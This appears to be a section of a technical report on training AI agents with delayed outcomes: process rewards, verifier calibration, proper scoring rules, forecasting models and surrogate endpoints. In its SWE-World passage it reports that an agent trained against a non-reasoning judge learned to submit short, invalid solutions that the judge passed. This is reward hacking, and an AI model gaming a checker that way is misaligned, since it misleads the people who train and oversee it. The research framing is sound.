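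Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested the critics that ordinary reinforcement learning trains alongside an agent. They took one point in a rollout, sampled several possible actions and ran each to the end several times to see which was better. The critic ranked pairs of actions better than chance when the end of the task was near, but only barely so when it was far away. This is a concern for scoring early actions in long tasks, since a critic can predict the overall result fairly well and still be unable to identify which action helped.

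Their method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic: the probability p that the task will eventually succeed. The credit for the action at step t is a weighted sum of the changes in p from then on,

A = (p_{t+1} − p_t) + λ(p_{t+2} − p_{t+1}) + λ²(p_{t+3} − p_{t+2}) + …,

where the last p is the actual result, 1 or 0. If λ is 1, everything in between cancels and the credit is the actual result minus p_t. The prediction then serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. If λ is 0, the credit is just the next change in p, which for every action but the last is entirely a prediction. Values in between mix observed and predicted reward.

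SCALE also reduces the weight of this credit when the predictions are poor. Suppose 60% of rollouts in a batch succeed. Predicting 60% every time would give an average squared error of 0.24. If the critic's error is 0.18, it is a quarter lower. SCALE multiplies this quarter by the share of the variation in results that the critic explains. If the critic's errors average zero, that share is also a quarter, and the credit gets about 6% of its maximum weight. Across five sets of agent tasks, SCALE beat the other training methods in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate. But the safeguard requires the actual result of every rollout in the batch, which the support agent's trainer doesn't have.

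### How well the scores match true success rates

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether process reward scores match the probability that a partial solution will succeed. They had six language models solve maths problems, stopped the solutions at each step, and compared the score with the share of new continuations from that point that succeeded. Their main test used the Qwen group's 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

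The scores were usually too high. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success across groups of similar predictions. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, it was between 10 and 28 percentage points, depending on which model wrote the solutions. On AIME, a harder American school competition, it was between 24 and 51 points.

Some of this overestimation follows from the labels. The Qwen group trained its model on hard labels, which count a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it succeeds. If the true chance of success is 25%, that happens 90% of the time, so even a model that predicted its labels perfectly would give a score of about 0.9. Such a score may be fine for detecting wrong steps, which was the Qwen group's aim, but it is a poor estimate of the chance of success.

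Park and colleagues recalibrated the model using 500 other problems, which cut the gap to between 9 and 15 points on MATH and to 10 points or less on AIME. The small gap on AIME partly reflects how hard the problems are. The smallest language model solves only 0.4% of them on a single attempt, so a predictor that always forecast failure for it would be almost perfectly calibrated.

Recalibration made a large difference when the scores controlled how many attempts to make at each problem. For the smallest language model, the original scores overestimated the chance of success so much that the system made only about one attempt per MATH problem and got 22.8% right. With recalibrated scores it made about 41 attempts and got 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it got from always making 64. Park and colleagues note that calibration isn't necessary for ranking solutions.

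A model trained on soft labels can still be poorly calibrated. Qiao and colleagues trained a standard model on soft labels and found an average calibration error of 26 points across four sets of picture-based problems. Their method trains several predictors, gives more weight to those that best fit held-out success counts, and then shifts weight toward the lower predictions. It reduced the error to 19 points, but accuracy from choosing the best of 16 solutions rose only from 55.0% to 56.5%.

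Other methods have had mixed results. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a model to predict both the chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, the model's calibration error was 29 points, worse than the standard model's. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) recalibrates existing scores, which generally helped across six language models except where the scores were already well calibrated.

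### What the method needs from the environment

For Monte Carlo labelling, the trainer must be able to return to the same point repeatedly, and each continuation must end with a result the trainer can see. A maths problem meets both requirements, since returning to a step only means copying the text so far. Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesaler also meets them, since they could restore the business to the morning of Day 60.

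The support agent's customer meets neither condition. To label the sixth message in a conversation, the company would have to restore the customer's account and memory eight times, then wait ninety days to see in how many of the eight attempts the customer renewed.

Some methods remove the first requirement. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to tell the steps of successful robot attempts from those of failed ones. The robot earns extra reward for steps that resemble those of past successes, and no one has to restart an attempt in the middle. This made training roughly twice as fast for one kind of robot-control model. The method still uses the result of every new attempt, in the reward and to update the classifier. The proof that the extra reward doesn't change which behaviour is best also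 assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, but customers can respond differently to the same action.

The company could do something similar with old conversations. For each message, the rest of the conversation serves as a single continuation, labeled 1 if the customer renewed and 0 if not. A model trained on enough of these conversations could estimate how the chance of renewal changed from message to message, which would help decide which of twenty messages deserves the credit. That would shorten the delay within the conversation, but only because the company had already waited ninety days for the outcomes in its records. The estimates would also reflect how often customers renewed after talking to the agents or people in those old conversations.

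Alternatively, the company could simulate the customer, run several continuations and have another model forecast renewal at the end of each. It would then have process rewards the same afternoon, but errors in the final forecasts would carry over into them. If the forecasting model overrates apologies, the process reward model will learn to favour any message that makes a later apology more likely.

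## Language models that judge whether finished work will succeed

A rollout is mostly text, so a language model can read the finished work and forecast the result. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring the work. A discriminative verifier, the older kind, is a language model with an extra output that produces a number between 0 and 1 without writing anything.

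*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares a discriminative verifier with a generative one on a grade-school math problem in which two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution being judged gave the total as $8 a month instead of $16. The discriminative verifier scored the solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price, found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015.

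### Three questions about one code change

Suppose a coding agent repairs the invoice export that the support agent's customer complained about. Its new code loads every invoice into memory and then writes the file. A trainer could check the change with a verifier, which would mark it correct because it passes tests that export a few dozen invoices. The trainer could also check it against a rubric, a list of requirements such as adding a test and leaving unrelated files alone, and the change would meet those too.

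The third question is whether the change will succeed in the long run, for instance by still being in place after ninety days. In this example, the answer is no, because a month later the largest customer exports 200,000 invoices, the server runs out of memory and the team reverts the change. Nobody could have observed that outcome when the agent finished. The opposite can also happen, when a change fails an outdated test but stays in use for years.

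A verifier learns to predict whatever its training labels record, so rewording the prompt isn't enough to turn a judge of correctness into a good forecaster. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of how well a verifier predicts whether a change will survive. Kraishan found that projects keep most agent-written changes, so a verifier that always predicted survival would be right at least 85% of the time without distinguishing between any of them.

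### From a prompt to a probability

The prompt contains the task, the rollout and the question, but the rollout can be too long to fit. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that a verifier limited to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) could process only 12.5% of their software rollouts, compared with 99.5% at 128,000 tokens.

In the simplest design the verifier answers with one word, yes or no. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the trainer can read off the score without waiting for the word itself. If l_y and l_n are the log-probabilities of the two answers, Shum and colleagues' score is

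r = exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n)).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60, "no" has 0.20 and other tokens share the rest, the score is 0.75.

Training a verifier to reason requires examples of good reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write these examples and kept those that reached the right verdict. A guess is right half the time, so this filter alone would keep some bad reasoning. They therefore also showed the model a correct solution while it wrote, though the finished verifier doesn't see one.

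Once the model has written that a step is wrong, it is almost certain to answer "no", even if it would have missed the error on another attempt. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample 32 pieces of reasoning and average the probability of "yes", which reduces the noise in the score but not its bias. For one solution with an algebra mistake, the average was 0.438, which suggests that many of the samples missed the mistake.

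The verifier can instead write its probability as a number, which a program then extracts. This makes it easier to express a 62% chance at the end of a long argument. The trainer has to decide what to do when the number is missing. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to forecast world events, treats a missing number during training as the worst possible forecast.

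### Why the scoring rule matters

If the results of past work are known, the trainer can improve the verifier by reinforcement learning. *Critique-Coder* does this for programs: *Critique-Coder* (2025) gives a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the known result and 0 otherwise. This is a sensible way to train verdicts but a poor way to train forecasts. Let p be the true chance of success and s the chance that the verifier answers "yes". The average reward is

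sp + (1 − s)(1 − p),

which is highest at s = 1 whenever p is above 50%. The verifier learns to answer "yes" every time, whether the chance is 55% or 95%, and two rollouts that deserve different rewards get the same one.

A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest, on average, when the forecaster states the true probability. The most common is the negative Brier score, −(q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 or 0. Its average is

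−(q − p)² − p(1 − p),

so the best choice is q = p. For a customer with an 80% chance of renewing, a forecast of 80% loses 0.16 on average, one of 100% loses 0.20 and one of 50% loses 0.25.

Proper scoring rules all have the same ideal answer, but training with different ones can produce different forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained one model with five of them. The Brier score gave the best AUC, and the logarithmic score gave the best calibration. This is slight evidence for using the Brier score when rewards only have to rank rollouts within a group.

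Dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Suppose the chance of renewal is 80% and the verifier's sampled forecasts cluster closely around 80%. If the customer renews, the scores −(1 − q)² differ little from one another. If the customer cancels, the scores −q² are about four times as spread out. Dividing by the spread therefore quadruples the weight of a renewal relative to a cancellation. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the probability that the verifier is then trained towards by dividing each outcome's chance by the spread of its scores and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Here, 0.8/1 and 0.2/4 rescale to 94% and 6%, so training pushes a correct forecast of 80% towards 94%. The imbalance grows as the forecast rises, so the forecast keeps climbing.

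Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. One forecast gave zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. Ye and colleagues also got better probabilities without the division, though their model's top choice was right about as often. But without the division, Turtel and colleagues' model began to mix Chinese with English and write gibberish, so they added penalties for both.

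### Training on outcomes that have since resolved

A company that wants a verifier for late outcomes can train it on old cases whose outcomes are now known:

1. Collect past cases, with the date of every document and of the outcome.
2. Choose a forecast date before the outcome and hide everything later.
3. Ask the model for a probability.
4. Reward it with a proper scoring rule, using what actually happened.

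Most published work of this kind forecasts world events, because prediction markets and newspapers supply dated outcomes for free. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and about 100,000 generated ones. The model saw only headlines from before each forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The market's prices scored 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market.

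Keeping outcomes hidden from a forecasting model is difficult. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used language models to generate roughly 52,000 questions from news articles. At one stage, more than 40% of the questions contained their own answers, and training on questions with such leaks made the model worse. They also avoided search engines, which can return articles updated after the event. Trained on clean data, their 8-billion-parameter model beat the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on Brier score across 302 questions from May to August 2025.

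The questions had open-ended answers, such as the name of a new prime minister. Under the Brier score alone, a correct guess made with low confidence received almost no reward, so the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer cut this to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its actual confidence.

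Ye and colleagues trained an agent that searches the news itself and forecasts each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Training raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. With only one date per event, the Brier score fell to 0.668. These scores add up the errors for all possible answers, so they aren't comparable with Turtel and colleagues' figures. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, which is encouraging for anyone who has few outcomes and waits a long time for them.

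According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had until then combined off-the-shelf models with good information-gathering. Ye and colleagues' untrained model scored 0.671 with a method of that kind, and training improved on that. Most of the improvement came from weighing evidence better. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, while giving other models the articles the trained model had found improved their scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. The gain from better weighing is relevant to the support agent's trainer, whose evidence is a fixed transcript. Even so, the trained agent typically gave the actual outcome only about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd had given it.

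The trainer can also use outcomes as they arrive. *FutureWorld* (2026) did this for eight consecutive days, and accuracy generally rose, but the method needs questions that resolve quickly. Private records can replace the news. Lightning Rod, a company that sells this kind of training, reports training a model on hospital notes, with outcomes taken from later in each patient's record. Training cut the model's calibration error by about 70%, and the model slightly beat GPT-5 on Brier score.

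Renewal records can mislead a verifier because some outcomes become known sooner than others, a problem Turtel and colleagues also had to avoid. A question such as "Will this happen by December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so the questions that have already resolved include too many yeses. Similarly, a cancellation may be known after ten days but a renewal only after ninety. If the company collects every known outcome on 1 June, all the conversations it collects from the previous ninety days will be with customers who cancelled. The verifier could then learn that any mention of a recently launched feature predicts cancellation. The company can avoid this by waiting until each conversation is at least ninety days old before using it, even if the customer cancels sooner.

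The larger problem is that each world event happens once, so event forecasters never have to compare four attempts at the same task. Hathidara (2026) tested such comparisons in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, training an agent in simulated environments to state, at every step, the probability that its attempt would succeed. On recorded attempts, the AUC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did as well or better in two of the three environments. When the agent trained on its own live attempts, it learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It remained harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which group-relative rewards require.

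### Judges that replace running the code

Software verifiers do compare attempts at the same task, but most are trained on test results, which arrive soon after the rollout. They are meant to save computing or add detail to a pass-or-fail result. Shum and colleagues labelled rollouts by running the tests, trained a verifier on those labels, and then used its score as a reward. An agent trained on test results alone solved 51.8% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on both test results and the verifier's score solved 54.8%. On four other benchmarks, the verifier alone was about as good a reward as the tests alone.

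They also found that a verifier can be good at picking the best attempt and still fail as a reward. Two early versions improved results by almost the same amount (4.7% and 4.5%) when used to choose among finished attempts. When used as rewards, one kept training stable, but the other, which had an AUC about 0.1 lower and worse calibration, made training collapse. Training uses the scores of all the attempts, while choosing the best one only requires the top score to be right.

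*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent without running any tests. Ordinary software still handles reading and editing files. When the agent runs a program, one language model predicts its output. When the agent submits its change, a second model writes a predicted test report and then a verdict of pass or fail. Both models learned from records of real runs.

The larger version of the second model agreed with the real tests on 77.0% of submissions, and GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model without this training, agreed on 76.8%. Untrained judges do not always perform this well. When Xia and colleagues had an untrained 8-billion-parameter model choose among five attempts at each agent task, the average score was 52.1, no better than the 52.7 from a single attempt.

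Reinforcement learning in SWE-World raised the agent's success rate on real tests from 52.0% to 55.0%, even though the smaller judge used in training was wrong about a quarter of the time. This training depended on the judge's reasoning, which raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% in a comparison on 4,000 training examples. When Sun and colleagues trained the agent against a judge that did not reason, the agent soon learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the judge passed.

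None of these labels was delayed, and the judge saw the tests and a correct reference solution, both hidden from the agent. A forecaster of renewals could not have comparable information. SWE-World is therefore good evidence that an imperfect judge can be used to train an agent, but weak evidence that a judge can predict what happens after the tests pass.

### Critics trained on merged and surviving code

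*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to late outcomes. It uses 151,837 segments of real use of OpenHands, a coding agent, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished. There are two delayed labels. Whether the project merged the pull request containing the work is known for 9,750 segments (6%), and code survival, the share of the segment's lines still present in the final merged version, is known for 5,349 (4%).

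Wang and colleagues had only 4,266 survival labels to train on after setting some aside for testing. Shum and colleagues had found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse attempts as the number of candidates grew. To make up for the shortage, Wang and colleagues had a language model mark every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. They then trained a small critic to predict both these features and the outcome.

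The best critic had an AUC of 0.69 for predicting code survival, but this result depended on how the labels were used. It came from counting a segment as a success only if all its code survived, and two other ways of using the same labels gave 0.51 and 0.54. Critics trained only on benchmark tests scored 0.45 for survival and 0.48 for merging, no better than guessing, so learning to predict test results did not help them predict either outcome.

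Wang and colleagues used the critic to choose training examples for a coding model, not as a reward for reinforcement learning. The model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before this training, 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on the critic's choices and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived. Selecting by the critic's predictions gave about a third of the improvement that selecting by real outcomes did, but that gain is only six tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance.

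Even the survival label covers only the period before the merge, so the invoice export change would get a perfect score, although the team reverted it a month after merging. A company could extend the label to ninety days by following each change after the merge, but it would find few failures. At the revert rates in Kraishan's data, the project would later undo only about 330 to 780 of 5,349 labelled segments.

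## How well calibrated the judges are

The first premise for using real predictors was that their forecasts are accurate on past work. Researchers have tested this mostly on coding, web and game tasks, where results arrive within minutes. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, which combines two kinds of error in one number.

### Splitting the Brier score

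Suppose a judge reads ten support conversations, each with a different customer. It gives five of the customers a 100% chance of renewing, and four of them renew. It gives the other five an 80% chance, and two renew. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first five and 2 for the second five, so the Brier score is 3/10, or 0.30.

Let q_k be a forecast that the judge gives to n_k of the N cases, o_k the share of those cases that succeed, and o the share that succeed overall. Then

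Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(q_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum measures miscalibration and equals 0.5 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.10. The second sum measures discrimination and equals 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The formula subtracts it because separating likely renewals from unlikely ones improves the score. The last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and depends only on the customers. The score is therefore 0.10 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.30.

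A second judge that gives every customer 60% has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so it scores 0.24. It beats the first judge even though it is useless as a reward. If the trainer corrects the first judge's forecasts to 80% and 40%, its score improves to 0.20, but its AUC stays at 0.71 because the order of the customers hasn't changed.

### Which errors a reward can tolerate

Suppose four attempts at the same task have true success rates of 30%, 30%, 50% and 50%. A judge that adds 40 points to every forecast still produces the right advantages (−10, −10, +10 and +10 points), because the shared error cancels.

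Now suppose a judge is right about three of the attempts but overrates the first by 40 points because it ends with a confident summary. The forecasts are 70%, 30%, 50% and 50%, and the advantages are +20, −20, 0 and 0. This judge's average error is 10 points, a quarter of the other judge's, yet training on its forecasts reinforces one of the two worst attempts and neither of the two best.

What counts for group-relative training is therefore discrimination between attempts at the same task, but most published AUCs pool attempts at different tasks.

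The probabilities themselves matter when the trainer compares scores across tasks. If a company keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations as training examples, a judge that overrates billing conversations will put too many of them in the set. The probabilities also matter when predicted rewards are in the same group as observed ones. For example, a trainer might run the attempts that are easy to run and predict the results of the others. If the judge's predictions are 30 points too high, the agent learns to produce attempts that are hard to run.

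Some ways of combining predicted and observed outcomes limit the harm from a badly calibrated judge. Shum and colleagues combined tests with a verifier's score between 0 and 1. An attempt that solved the issue earned 1 plus the score, a finished attempt that failed earned the score alone, and an unfinished one earned the score minus 0.5. However badly calibrated the verifier is, a failed attempt can't earn more than a solved one. But an unfinished attempt with a score of 0.9 would still earn 0.4, more than a finished attempt that failed with a score of 0.3.

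Decisions to stop also depend on probabilities. If a support agent is meant to hand a customer over to a person when it forecasts a chance of renewal below 50%, but its forecasts are 40 points too high, it will almost never hand anyone over.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Language models asked about their own work are usually far too optimistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one version it saw only the task and the existing code. In others it saw the attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, or the finished change. In the last version it saw the finished change and was instructed to look for bugs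 before giving a probability.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
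| Brier score after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score of always forecasting the actual rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The overconfidence is large enough that the small sample hardly matters. A company that accepted every change an ordinary review rated at 70% or higher would accept 72% of the changes that failed.

The AUCs are less certain. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT's forecasts after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the finished change than after. This could be chance, but one case suggests how seeing the change might make forecasts worse. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the forecaster put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of an internal Chromium setting. It raised the forecast to 82% after seeing the agent's change, which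 looked plausible but failed.

Forecasts made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but the forecasts for attempts that eventually succeeded and those that failed stayed within five percentage points of each other.

Other agents show the same optimism. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, agents were 77% confident on average but succeeded 31% of the time. Their confidence predicted failure poorly early on and much better near the end. This is a problem for stopping tasks early, but less of one for assigning rewards, because the judge can read the whole rollout. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated the scores they would reach on long, specialised tasks. More information improved calibration, but more reasoning made almost no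 difference.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to forecast their success from the task description alone, before they started work in a computer terminal. On 100 tasks, the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and two 9-billion-parameter models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models' forecasts fell by less than their success rates.

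### Telling a good attempt from an easy task

Suvarna and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a reward requires. One of the small models, Qwen3.5-9B, made 32 attempts at each task. Each model then scored all 32, and the researchers took the one it scored highest. On the easier set, picking at random would succeed 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would reach 85.0%. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 64.6% of the time, about half of the possible improvement over random picking. The small models' choices succeeded 54.2% and 55.4% of the time, less than a third of the possible improvement.

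On one of the harder tasks, only one of the 32 attempts had worked. Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successes, so its choice was no better than a random one. GLM-5.2 found the attempt that worked. This is good evidence that a capable judge can tell successful attempts from failed ones on the same task. However, terminal rollouts contain direct evidence of the result, such as error messages and test output, while a support transcript contains nothing comparable about a renewal ninety days away.

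Hathidara, who trained agents to forecast their own success at every step, separated these abilities more carefully. Forecasts can rank steps well because they reflect how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how far along it is. Hathidara therefore calculated the AUC between tasks, using each task's average forecast, between successful and failed attempts at the same task, and between successful and failed attempts at the same task and step number.

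In a simulated household, training cut the calibration error from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always forecasting 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

Over the first three steps, the AUC between tasks rose from 0.83 before training to between 0.85 and 0.90 afterwards, although the improvement was clear for only one of the four reward formulas. Within tasks, it went from 0.61 to between 0.59 and 0.66, with no reliable change. At most 20 tasks had both a success and a failure, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. In TextWorld, a text adventure, the within-task AUC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no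 gain over the whole attempt.

A model's internal activity may contain better information than its stated confidence. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the last-layer activity of three small coding models at the end of each action. They averaged the recordings over each attempt, compressed the average to 64 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them to predict success. The classifier's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84 across Bash, SQL and Python tasks, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a forecast based on the probabilities the models gave to their own words.

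A well-calibrated forecast can still be poor at telling successes from failures. In one of their comparisons, on one model's Python tasks, the forecast from word probabilities had the lowest calibration error in the study, 0.2 points, but its AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The classifier had a calibration error of 4 points and an AUC of 0.78. Each model made only one attempt at each task, so these AUCs don't show how well the classifier would rank several attempts at the same task.

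Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that most commercial interfaces don't give access to a model's internal activity. But a trainer can read the internal activity of the policy being trained, since training already requires access to the model.

### Verifiers that choose equally well but train differently

Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers, a good one that kept training stable and a bad one that made it collapse. Both had been trained on 20,000 rollouts. The good verifier's rollouts came from several agents and datasets, with two successes for every failure. The bad verifier's rollouts had one success for every four failures, and all came from a single dataset and from a different model than the one it would later score.

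The bad verifier had a lower AUC and about three times the calibration error. It often gave low scores to attempts that had solved the issue and high scores to attempts that hadn't. A third verifier, trained on only 5,000 rollouts, showed the same weaknesses and did similar harm. An agent trained on its scores solved 15% of the tasks in Terminal Bench, compared with 30% for an agent trained on test results.

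Shum and colleagues conclude that both discrimination and calibration matter for training, but the evidence for discrimination is stronger. Their training method compares attempts within a group, so a bias shared by the whole group would cancel out, while any overlap between the scores of good and bad attempts would remain. The bad verifiers were worse in both respects, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. A cleaner test would recalibrate a bad verifier, which would leave its ranking unchanged, and train with it again.

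Calibration alone doesn't prevent a verifier from introducing systematic bias into the update, so their mathematical argument that it does is wrong as stated. The judge that gives every customer 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its expected update is zero, while the expected update from real renewals generally isn't. For the two to match, the forecast must equal the chance of success given the *rollout*, whereas calibration only requires it to equal the average chance among all rollouts with the same score.

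Their other experiments show that a verifier's calibration can get much worse while its ranking of attempts changes little. When the verifier scored one coding agent, changing its training data from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures raised the calibration error from 8 to 35 points. The AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, and the success rate of the chosen attempts fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%.

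### Recalibration, bug-hunting and training

The cheapest remedy is to recalibrate the judge on held-out results. One common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces each forecast q with

q′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · log(q/(1 − q)) − b)).

Changing b moves all the forecasts up or down, and changing a spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as a is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, recalibration reduced the calibration error of the forecasts GPT made after the work from 42 points to 1. But those forecasts had an AUC of only 0.58, so most of the recalibrated ones must lie close to 35%, the overall success rate. They now reflect how poorly the judge separates successes from failures, which helps when deciding whether to stop but doesn't improve the ranking within a group.

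Recalibration needs few observed outcomes. If 80% of customers renew, the renewal rate in a sample of 100 past conversations will usually be within eight percentage points of the true rate. A company could also fit separate recalibration curves for small and large customers. That might improve the AUC across all customers, but it still couldn't change the ranking of four replies to the same customer.

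Asking a reviewer to look for bugs can help it distinguish successes from failures. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a faulty one-line fix an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new field and gave it 25%. The benefit depended on the model. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. GPT's fell almost uniformly, by 11 and 12, and Platt scaling corrected its calibration much better than asking for bugs did.

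The last two patterns suggest a real improvement in ranking, though neither is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). Bug-hunting cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review. Kaddour and colleagues measured the improvement across different tasks, so even if it is real, it isn't yet evidence of better rewards within a group.

Training on outcomes could improve ranking the most, because the judge can learn which features of the work matter, but the results depend heavily on the data. Hathidara's agents mostly learned about tasks. Shum and colleagues trained their final verifier on about 100,000 rollouts, and using it to choose among 32 attempts raised one agent's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0%. This is a substantial gain within tasks, but it required far more labelled attempts than most companies have for late outcomes, and the labels came from software tests.

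### World events and agent work

Language models are much better at forecasting world events than at forecasting their own success. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. It compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

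In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the generated questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between questions. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. On market questions, the models are also given the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, as of August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price, after correction for the number of tests. A model may therefore score well on those questions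 with little skill beyond copying the price.

However, a contest between bots and current human forecasters supports the claim of parity. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

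Comparing four replies to the same customer is closer to conditional forecasting, which means estimating how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

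Some forecasting skill should carry over to judging. A good forecaster starts from how often similar things happen, and a judge that did this would not give a 77% chance of success to work that succeeds 22% of the time. But this mainly improves calibration, which recalibration can already fix. Finding small differences between attempts is a separate skill, and the institute can test something close to it with the Freeciv experiments that Alexander describes. In this strategy game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times, then compare the change's predicted effect with its actual effect. A trainer would want to make the same comparison for two replies to the same customer.

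## Surrogate endpoints in drug approval

The second premise for using real predictors was that a change that raises the forecast also raises the outcome. Medicine has the longest record on this question. A trial that waits for enough deaths to compare two treatments can take more than a decade, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement like these, used to judge a treatment in place of how long patients live or how they feel.

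### What Prentice required of a surrogate

Researchers usually choose a surrogate because it is correlated with the outcome. For example, patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome.

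Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, his two criteria are

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).

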